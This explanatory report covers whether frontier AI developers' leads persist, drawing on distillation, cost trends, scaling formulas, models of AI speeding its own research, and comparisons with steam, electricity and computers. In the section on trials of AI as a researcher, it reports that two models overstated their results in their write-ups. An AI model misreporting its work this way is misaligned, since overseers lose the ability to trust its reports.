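Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and US science adviser Michael Kratsios has made a similar accusation against Moonshot. The Decoder suggests that the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 support the accusation. A distilled model could well be weaker at tasks that were rare in the outputs it was trained on. But a model would also score poorly if its developer had spent little on training it to hack, so the scores alone can't show whether Kimi K3 was distilled.

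Even if the accusations are true, it is unclear how much distillation helps followers keep up. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, thinks the amount of text MiniMax may have collected could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. But a several-fold saving in compute would close only part of a tenfold gap, so followers probably have other help too.

One test is whether followers fall further behind after a leader cuts off access to its models. If they keep up mainly through distillation, their lag should grow within a model generation or two, and most for broad abilities. However, chip restrictions may tighten at about the same time, which would make it hard to tell what caused the change.

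### The falling price of a given ability

Costs fall faster for people who use models than for those who train them. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a model of a given ability falls 9-fold each year, the slowest of the trends that Epoch AI had found on different tasks by 2025. At that rate, a task that costs $10 today would cost $1.11 in a year and 12 cents in two.

This is the price of a fixed level of performance. A customer who always wants the best model gets a better one every few months but may pay as much as before, or more. Competition can also lower prices without any technical progress, which is one reason Gundlach and colleagues chose the slowest trend.

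Open-weight models often provide the abilities of frontier models from a few months earlier more cheaply. On hacking tasks that both models could solve reliably, UK AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, which was about as capable. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for the comparable Opus 4.5.

### Why the gap may eventually close

Gundlach and colleagues argue that even a leader whose spending grows exponentially will end up with little advantage. Their reason is diminishing returns. They use a standard formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

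L = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 remains however much compute is used, because some of what people write is unpredictable. As C grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, and each further multiplication of compute reduces it by a smaller amount.

They compare a leader, whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a developer that spends $1,000 on every model it trains. Both start with the same budget. The leader pulls ahead at first, but its loss then nears the minimum and has little room to fall, while falling costs let the small developer keep reducing its own loss along the same curve. With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks after a little over three years. An older version of the formula puts the peak at about ten years, so the conclusion that the gap eventually narrows is more secure than the estimate of when.

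Their evidence from real models was mixed. The gap in test scores between the best models and those in a fixed low price range had narrowed a great deal. But the gap between the best models and those of a fixed size, which is closer to a fixed training budget, seemed to be constant or growing.

They also pointed out two ways the argument might fail. It applies to models that learn to imitate a fixed body of text, and a model that learns by trial and error, or from data it produces itself, may have no such floor. A tiny difference in skill can also decide who wins a contest.

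### When it stays open

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that the conclusion depends on how performance is measured. It is a follow-up to the earlier paper, and its team includes all three of that paper's authors. It calls a measure "meek" if the gap closes in the long run even though the leader's compute grows exponentially faster, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, provided that performance never falls as compute increases, because both developers approach the same limit. Many measures without a limit are mighty.

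A made-up example shows how one pair of models can produce both results. Each model's error is C^(−0.154), where C is effective compute, so halving the error takes about 90 times the compute. Both developers start with C = 1. The follower's effective compute grows 4-fold a year from falling costs alone. The leader also triples its spending each year, so its effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

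| Years | Follower's error | Leader's error | Difference | Ratio | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.2 | 0.4 years |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 1.7 | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.4 | 4.4 years |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 29 | 8.8 years |

The difference between the leader's and follower's error rates peaks after about three and a half years and then shrinks, but their ratio keeps rising, and so does the follower's lag. After ten years, the leader's model answers single questions correctly 98% of the time and the follower's 88%. After twenty years, both are right more than 98% of the time, and many users would stop noticing the difference.

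If a job has many steps and one mistake ruins it, the same error rates produce a widening gap in the length of job each model can do. After ten years, the leader's model has an even chance of getting through about 31 steps, and the follower's between 5 and 6. After twenty years, the figures are about 1,460 and 49, so the gap has grown from about 26 steps to more than 1,400.

A gap can close even on a measure with no upper limit if the measure rises too slowly with compute. Fogelson and colleagues show that, for measures that grow regularly, the threshold is log log C, where C is compute. This function rises so slowly that squaring the compute adds only 0.69. In the long run, the gap stays constant on a measure that rises at this rate and closes on one that rises more slowly. The length of job in the example rises far faster than this.

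The example assumes that the leader can keep tripling its spending, so it doesn't show that the leader's advantage compounds. The calculation doesn't establish that the better model would earn enough to cover that spending, and Fogelson and colleagues note that revenue would have to grow fast enough to justify it. They also assume that both developers follow the same curve. A leader that kept its best methods secret would slow the follower down, but a bounded gap would still close eventually as long as some progress spread to everyone.

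The lag of the follower in the table grows by more than five months every year. Real followers have done better, probably because their budgets have grown too. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much, which would explain a roughly constant lag in capability.

Even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the gap in the length of tasks they can complete can grow. The research group METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind, which means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours, so a model that far behind would manage about 7. Closed models' task lengths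 double every 5.5 months, so with the same lag, the gap would grow from 5 hours to 10 in that time.

Mozilla, which favours open models, also finds that their task lengths have been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If that continued, open models would catch up in under a year. Such forecasts have a poor record. In June 2026, Dborin extended the trend on one index until the lag reached zero, and used the resulting date in the title *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). Dborin didn't take the forecast seriously, because the average lag over 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. When that date came, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

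### Which uses resemble which measure

Many ordinary uses of AI benefit little from better models beyond a certain point. A company that wants totals copied correctly from its invoices gains almost nothing from a better model once 99.9% of them are right. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess. The strongest programs are still improving, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat people has no reason to pay for the best program.

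Software work can be of either kind. Fogelson and colleagues imagine one engineer who checks an AI's code every few hours and wants it to be correct, and another who wants to hand the AI the longest possible project. The first engineer will care less and less which model writes the code, while the second will keep wanting the best one. A company could easily move from the first position to the second as it comes to trust the AI.

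In direct contests, a bank's trading system or a team defending a network may gain a lot from a model that is slightly better than its opponent's, even if both score 99% on every test. A leader could therefore keep winning while the gap in test scores shrinks to almost nothing. Fogelson and colleagues leave such cases out of their framework because the reward depends on the rival's ability as well as one's own.

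Some dangers depend instead on whether a model reaches a certain level of capability. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was capable enough to do this, although better models existed. For capabilities like this one, a lead in compute provides time to prepare, and Fogelson and colleagues expect restrictions on a rival's compute to cause a similar delay.

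### What scores leave out about profit and power

Test scores don't measure how much customers will pay. Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Investors worry that such models will force down prices and the leaders' profit margins. So far, though, Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast while open-weight models have been only months behind. Either the last few months of progress are worth a lot to its customers, or they are paying for things the tests don't measure, such as reliability, support, and not having to run the model themselves.

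The monetary value of a lead measured in months is just as hard to estimate. A three-month lead could bring in most of a market's revenue if customers switch to the best model as soon as it appears, but it is worth far less for routine work that several models can do.

Scores also measure the performance of a single copy of a model. Suppose two developers have equally good models, but one has enough chips to run 100,000 copies and the other 10,000. The models would score the same on every test, yet the first developer could serve ten times as many customers, search ten times as much software for flaws, or run ten times as many experiments on its next model.

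## Growth models and research trials: AI that speeds its own development

AI systems now do part of the research behind new AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol worked by itself from a fairly vague prompt. When AI does this work, a developer's product becomes a complementary resource for making its next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, though no system can yet design and build its successor alone.

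Older technologies also helped to produce themselves. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers design chips on computers. Steam pumps made engines cheaper to run, but people still had to invent improvements such as the separate condenser. Computers do some of the design work, so they are closer to AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies probably have some feedback of this kind. Whether progress accelerates depends on how strong the feedback is.

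### The research equation

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = θ A^φ R^λ

Here A is software quality, which doubles when the same result takes half as much computing. The left side is how fast A rises, R is research input, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress speeds up when research input grows. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the rate of progress, but it is usually lower because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) captures the effect of past progress. If φ is 1, the same input always produces the same percentage improvement. If it is below 1, each further 1% takes more work because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

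Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Progress then depends on A to the power φ + λ, and it accelerates if this sum exceeds 1. In the following example, the first doubling of A takes a year in both cases:

| φ | λ | φ + λ | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
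| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 41.8 |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. No real system can do this, so the equation must stop applying at some point. In the bottom row, AI still does all the research and the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

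AI's history gives a rough idea of which row is more realistic. If A and R have both grown steadily and φ is below 1, the sum exceeds 1 exactly when A has grown faster than R. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that developers' staff has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips 3.3-fold, so suppose research input has tripled each year. The estimates they cite for growth in software efficiency range from about 2.5-fold a year, for pre-training at the frontier, to 10-fold for all stages of training. The lowest figure would put AI below the threshold and the highest well above it.

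In industries from farming to semiconductors, φ has been well below 1. Chip companies kept progress steady only by putting more and more effort into research, even though their engineers had better computers every year.

AI doesn't yet do all of the research, so the feedback is currently weaker than in the example. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by 15% for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. Since coding agents arrived, each point has raised it by about 9%. Over eight points, roughly the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, research productivity doubles at 9% a point and triples at 15%.

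On these numbers, the loop can't yet sustain an acceleration by itself, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. In a METR (2026) note, two of them call the calibration "very loose". The 9% comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, which are hard to convert into research productivity. Anthropic, for example, reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's *Notes* summarises Thomas Kwa's argument that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive, a much smaller gain than the increase in code.

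### Whether more researchers can make up for limited compute

AI researchers also need to run experiments, because most ideas about training have to be tried on actual models. The compute objection to rapid self-improvement is that if a developer had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments, many of the researchers might have little to do.

Its force depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, and developers respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. The inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table gives total research input for three elasticities when compute stays fixed, the two inputs have equal weight, and everything starts at 1:

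| Number of researchers | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even a million researchers could at most double the research input. Progress could then keep accelerating only if φ were above 1. In that case, even a constant team of humans would make progress accelerate, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

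The estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies had greatly increased compute per researcher. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. A fixed amount of compute runs fewer of these as frontier models grow, so by this measure compute had become more expensive relative to researchers. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

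Neither result is secure. A different way of calculating the price of compute lowered the first estimate to 0.89, just below the dividing line. The second has a more basic problem: Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed. A different but constant share would not affect the estimates. But a later estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%, so the one-third figure is doubtful even for OpenAI, the company it came from.

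Cunningham and colleagues call the attempt inconclusive and don't give an estimate of the elasticity. They ask developers to publish how they divide spending among staff, experiments and running AI for research, because outsiders have almost no data on the last.

Compute is one of several possible bottlenecks. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. As with faster coding and software releases, if AI already does 80 of a research project's 100 essential tasks almost instantly and people do the rest, making the AI ten times cheaper hardly speeds up the project. An AI that could also do 10 of the remaining 20 tasks would let the same people finish about twice as fast.

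*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology. It lets the same chips supply more AI research, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. If tasks are complements, whether progress accelerates depends heavily on the second effect. A developer could therefore run ten times as many AI researchers after an efficiency breakthrough and progress little faster.

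Even a real acceleration could be brief. AI may be good at improving kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. But a kernel that already uses half of the chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until another part limits the whole process.

Money could relieve some bottlenecks, since higher revenue buys more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include this second loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to unlimited growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough, so that speed is the main uncertainty. In its note, METR calls the evidence for each bottleneck less than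 overwhelming and doesn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Trials of AI as a researcher

If AI can choose experiments better than people can, it needs less compute for the same discovery. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute.

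That is the best evidence so far against the compute objection, because it amounts to replacing chips with better thinking. Models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The doubling can't continue indefinitely, since even a perfect researcher would need some experiments.

AI models did much worse at inventing a new method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew about the human method did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

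Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents entire research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and GPU credits. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

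The agents handled nearly all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashing machines. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the agents lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tested a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed.

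AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later raised. In response, the agents added caveats to their papers instead of changing the research, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. However, two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had their own ideas about how to answer the questions, knew that AI had written the papers.

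These results conflict with TasteVal's, because the agents in the conference trial were bad at deciding what to try next. Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8, so progress between the two may explain part of the difference. The tasks also differ, and someone can be good at choosing the next experiment but bad at noticing that a whole project is going nowhere. Giving Opus 5.5 a new set of unpublished questions would help separate the two explanations.

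The AI company Prime Intellect ran a trial between these extremes, in which agents without internet access repeatedly tried to improve a measured result. Some models chose and interpreted experiments much better than others, but none found a fundamentally new method. The best solutions combined ingredients similar to those in existing research.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches may fill many baskets on its first day and very few on its second. Likewise, a new AI model could bring a burst of small improvements without permanently speeding up research. Progress would stay faster only if each new robot could reach higher than the last.

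Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier AI development requires open-ended research and how much consists of improving results on well-defined measures. If most of it is the second kind of work, agents that can't write a good conference paper could still speed it up a great deal.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text, before it goes through the later stages of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

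Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, but one would expect an acceleration if AI had begun to speed up AI research.

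The increase is sevenfold partly because the earlier decline was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, but most of the improvement came from later training and from reasoning. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Because loss barely changed during three years of rapid progress, it could also exaggerate a later change.

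Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no matching speed-up. As a possible explanation, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use long outputs.

The forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers another explanation, which doesn't involve AI systems doing research. gw argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pre-training, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about that time, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition.

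If gw is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but if AI is responsible, it could continue or get faster. The period since February is too short to tell which explanation is right, and the sample of code is small. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

The loss data are also hard to reconcile with the trials. If AI caused most of the acceleration, it did so while leading models were still failing to invent a good training method. That is possible if faster engineering was enough, but the models' failures make gw's explanation more plausible.

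### Faster progress with the same lag

Whitfill and Wu quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that with AI building better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Faster progress alone doesn't show that a lead is growing, because a follower may speed up too.

Suppose a follower always stays four months behind the leader. If both triple their capability each year, measured on a scale with a true zero, the leader is 1.44 times as capable as the follower. If both speed up to tenfold growth a year, the leader is 2.15 times as capable. Faster growth widens the gap in capability at any given moment, even though the follower is still four months behind.

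The research equation gives a similar result. If two developers have the same chips and methods, the follower reaches each level four months after the leader, even in the accelerating example. In that example, four months is about a third of the time the first doubling takes, but longer than the tenth doubling takes. The lead stays the same in months but compounds when measured as a ratio, because better software speeds up the leader's research before it speeds up the follower's.

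The lag grows if the follower progresses more slowly than the leader did at each level, perhaps because it has fewer chips for experiments. Suppose it works at 80% of the leader's speed in the accelerating example. Its lag then grows from 4 months to 7, 9.6 and 11.9 months after the first, second and third doublings. If the leader's doublings always took 12 months, the lag would grow to 7, 10 and 13 months. The difference in speed is therefore enough to make the lag in months grow, even without AI feedback.

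*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and it moved ahead. Anthropic caught up when its own rate roughly doubled in late 2025. If speeding up first were enough to make a lead compound, OpenAI's lead should have kept growing.

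The data are sparse, and AI may have contributed little to research during OpenAI's speed-up. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's speed-up, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting the benefits of large-scale training in reasoning a year after OpenAI. Epoch AI found that three of its four capability measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, so a change in training methods can speed up progress without AI doing the research.

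### Whether ideas would still reach followers

Followers have stayed only months behind partly because they can copy methods and learn from stronger models' outputs. For the lag to stay the same number of months as progress speeds up, followers have to get this help as quickly as before and gain more from it. A follower that takes three months to train a model with a new idea would still take three months, but the leader would make more progress in that time.

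AI could help companies reproduce each other's results faster. In Epoch AI's test, models that already knew about the human training method did better than models that had to invent one. The models that knew the method were also newer, so their knowledge may not be the only reason they did better. But if agents are good at engineering and poor at original ideas, they should be especially useful for reproducing existing results.

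Published research helps followers only if leaders keep publishing it. Pachocki writes that releasing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this disadvantage. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's curve. Rivals can learn from these curves how good the models are, but not how to build them.

Some advantages, such as large datasets, are also harder to copy than ideas. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. A researcher who changes jobs can remember a design and explain how to filter data, but can't memorize an enormous dataset. The advantage would be greatest for private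 data, which this experiment didn't include.

Hiring a competitor's researchers may also become less useful. People who choose and run experiments know which ideas failed and can take that knowledge to a rival. But if thousands of AI agents do this work, much of that knowledge may be in records that no employee has read, and a leak of those records would then be worth more to a rival than any single recruit.

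Some followers want to avoid the limits of distillation. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model from scratch because it considers distilled abilities harder to steer, though faster to acquire. Microsoft has an interest in promoting its own approach, but a company that rejects distillation gives up one of the quickest ways to catch up.

Followers can also use a leader's released models for their own research, so selling a strong model gives rivals some of the same speed-up. A leader could prevent this by keeping its best model for internal use. Rivals could then neither use that model nor learn from its outputs, and their lag could grow even if the leader's released models all seemed only a few months ahead. But the leader would give up the revenue from selling that model, which it may need to pay for the chips that its AI researchers run on.

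## Testing the analogies: where AI follows earlier technologies and where it departs

Economists have used the history of electricity to forecast the effects of a new technology before, and enough time has passed to check how well this worked. The best-known example is Paul David's 1990 comparison between electric motors and computers, which he reviewed in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000).

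### How well electricity forecast the computer

Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. Electric motors provided about 5% of factory drive in 1899 and 11% in 1904. American businesses were therefore about as computerised around 1990 as American factories were electrified at the start of the century, long before the productivity surge of the 1920s. David concluded that it was too soon to be disappointed by computers' effect on productivity.

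A technology that cuts costs has its largest effect on productivity growth when it has spread about halfway. Suppose a new method cuts costs by a fifth and spreads along an S-shaped curve. Few firms switch early and few are left to switch late, so average costs fall fastest around the middle.

David was right to expect an improvement when many economists doubted it, and the computer surge began within a decade. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, puts growth in US output per hour at roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, before it faded. Bloom and colleagues' figure for 1995 to 2006 was only 2.2%, probably because it covers more of the economy. Nothing in the history of electricity suggested that growth would fade so soon. US total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966, nearly the same rate as during electrification.

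David wrote in 2000 that close numerical matches between electricity and the computer were probably coincidences, and that the computer's path would depend on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make. In one of his own matches, motors on the factory floor grew by 26.2% a year relative to all factory drive from 1899 to 1914, and computer services grew by 26.4% a year relative to all equipment services from 1979 to 1997. But his computer data stopped in 1992, so he had extrapolated the last five years, which is a good reason for caution about such matches.

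Steam was even slower to affect growth. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, estimated how much each technology added to growth through investment in it and productivity gains in producing it. Computers, software and communication equipment added about 0.7 percentage points a year to US growth until the mid-1990s, and more than twice that in the late 1990s. Steam never added as much as 0.7 points a year between 1780 and 1860, even with a generous allowance for its effects on other industries. Britain had about 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800, 160,000 in 1830 and 1.7 million in 1870, when steam engines still made up only about 2.5% of its capital stock.

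Before 1919, electricity added about half as much to growth as computers later did. In the 1920s it added roughly 1 percentage point a year, mostly because manufacturers redesigned their factories. Crafts therefore thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much from computers so soon. The comparison somewhat favours computers, because statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality and can't do the same for old engines.

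Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in a survey also called *General Purpose Technologies*, made a more ambitious forecast that has done badly so far. They expected faster growth in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s. The economist Robert Gordon, by contrast, expected computers to do less than electricity had. The survey dated the start of each era to when the technology reached 1% of the median industry's horsepower or capital, which gave 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computers. Electricity's spread had levelled off by 1929, but computers were still spreading when Jovanovic and Rousseau wrote.

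Output per hour in US businesses grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, by David's figures. If it has averaged about 2% since 2000, it would have to grow by more than 4% a year until 2050 to prove Jovanovic and Rousseau right. AI might raise growth that much, but economists would then have to decide whether AI was a new technology or a late stage of the computer.

### Why electricity and computers spread differently

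Jovanovic and Rousseau found that American manufacturing industries adopted electricity at about the same time and to a similar degree. Computers spread unevenly. By 1975, computers and software made up more than 5% of the capital stock in six of 62 sectors, while some sectors hardly used them until after 1985.

This is surprising because computers got cheaper much faster. In Jovanovic and Rousseau's 2003 draft, the price index for electricity falls 10-fold over the twentieth century, while the one for computers falls 10,000-fold in about four decades. One possible reason is that buyers can save money by waiting when prices are falling. If a $1,000 computer will cost $800 next year, buying it now makes sense only if a year's use is worth more than $200. Someone who pays for AI by the month has no such reason to wait, though a developer buying chips does.

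Another reason is that hardware was only part of the cost. David cites an estimate that the price of computer services, which include software, fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993. The price of electricity fell by 7.0% a year from 1899 to 1948, so the two look much more alike on this measure. Including support and training, owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price. Similarly, the price of running an AI model can fall steeply while the cost of a finished piece of work falls much less.

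The technologies also differed in how they benefited their users. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) argues that economists have concentrated on the cost of adapting to a technology and neglected its particular benefit. The paper reinterprets data on 86,879 American business sites in 2000. Sites in large cities were more likely to use the internet for complicated internal systems, which required expertise that was easier to find there. But sites in small towns were more likely to use email and web browsing, because cheap communication was worth most to firms far from their customers and suppliers.

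Agrawal and colleagues describe AI as a drop in the cost of prediction, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information. A bank that already records its fraud losses can use better predictions at once, while a firm with no such records must first collect them. The main benefit of a language model may be a cheap first draft, which would help a different group of firms. The places that struggled to adopt computers may therefore not be the ones that struggle with AI.

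### Four technologies compared

The dates in the first row of this table are rough, because the measures of wide use differ and steam had no comparable point.

| | Steam | Electricity | Computers | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First product to wide use | About 100 years (Watt's engine in 1769 to 1.7 million horsepower in 1870) | 23 years (Niagara power line in 1896 to half of factory drive in 1919) | 16 years (mass-market PCs in 1977 to 46% of workers in 1993) | 7 years (GPT-2 in 2019 to 45% of workers in 2026) |
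| Infrastructure already in place | Coal mines, canals | Very little | Power grid, telephone lines | Internet, PCs, phones |
| Producers | One leading firm, many local builders | Many power companies, later large regional networks | Many PC makers, few standards | A handful at the frontier |
| Life of main assets | Decades | Decades | Years | Years for chips, longer for buildings and grid connections |
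| Ease of copying | Needs skilled builders | Needs a new power station | Easy for software, hard for chips | Easy for weights, hard for chips |
| Supplies its own complements | Pumps water from coal mines | Hardly | Helps engineers design chips and software | Writes software, trains staff, suggests new ways of working |

The dates for PCs and AI come from *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), which counts from the first usable product. The internet is not in the table but is the closest match. About 42% of American workers used it at work in 2001, six years after it opened to commerce.

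GPT-2 is a questionable starting point, since few workers could have done much with it. Esposito and Zhang also date the products that set a mass standard, the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in late 2022. Counting from those dates, computers took 12 years to reach nearly half of workers, and AI took about three and a half years.

AI spread quickly partly because people already had the devices and internet connections they needed to use it. *Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) points out that ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users in two months. A factory owner in 1890 who wanted electric power might have had to build a generator first. The internet had the same advantage as AI, because many offices already had computers and telephone lines.

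Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that having access to a product is different from using it. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), cites a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Someone who had paid for an early PC probably used it a good deal, so AI may have spread more slowly than PCs when measured by hours of use. Firms are also behind their workers in adopting AI. About 24% of American employers used it in October 2026, up from 17% eleven months earlier.

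Existing networks help developers much less. The internet can deliver a model's answers anywhere, but the model runs in a data centre that may have taken years to get power.

### Whether AI can replace scarce complements

Factories that adopted electric motors needed engineers, who were scarce, to reorganise the work. AI may be able to do some of the reorganising itself. A small firm that once needed a programmer to connect two databases can ask a coding agent to do it, and the same system can explain the result to the staff.

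Hospitals would be a good place to test whether AI can replace local technical expertise. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study of American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Six years later, those without a large local pool of health technology workers still had substantially higher costs and little benefit. If AI can replace such workers, small-town hospitals should gain about as much from it as city hospitals do, but if the old gap reappears, the technology still depends on local expertise.

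AI may already be helping people start firms. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found 10 to 20% more new firms in industries where AI can do more of the founder's work. However, by early 2026, hiring by new establishments had not risen faster in industries more exposed to AI. Founders may be using AI in place of their first employees, or the new firms may be too young to have hired many people.

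Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will still slow AI down. Much of what people know about their work exists only in their heads, so a system may have to learn each organisation's routines separately. Trial and error is also slow where mistakes have serious consequences. A chess program can play itself millions of times in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how fast developers could expand testing on real roads.

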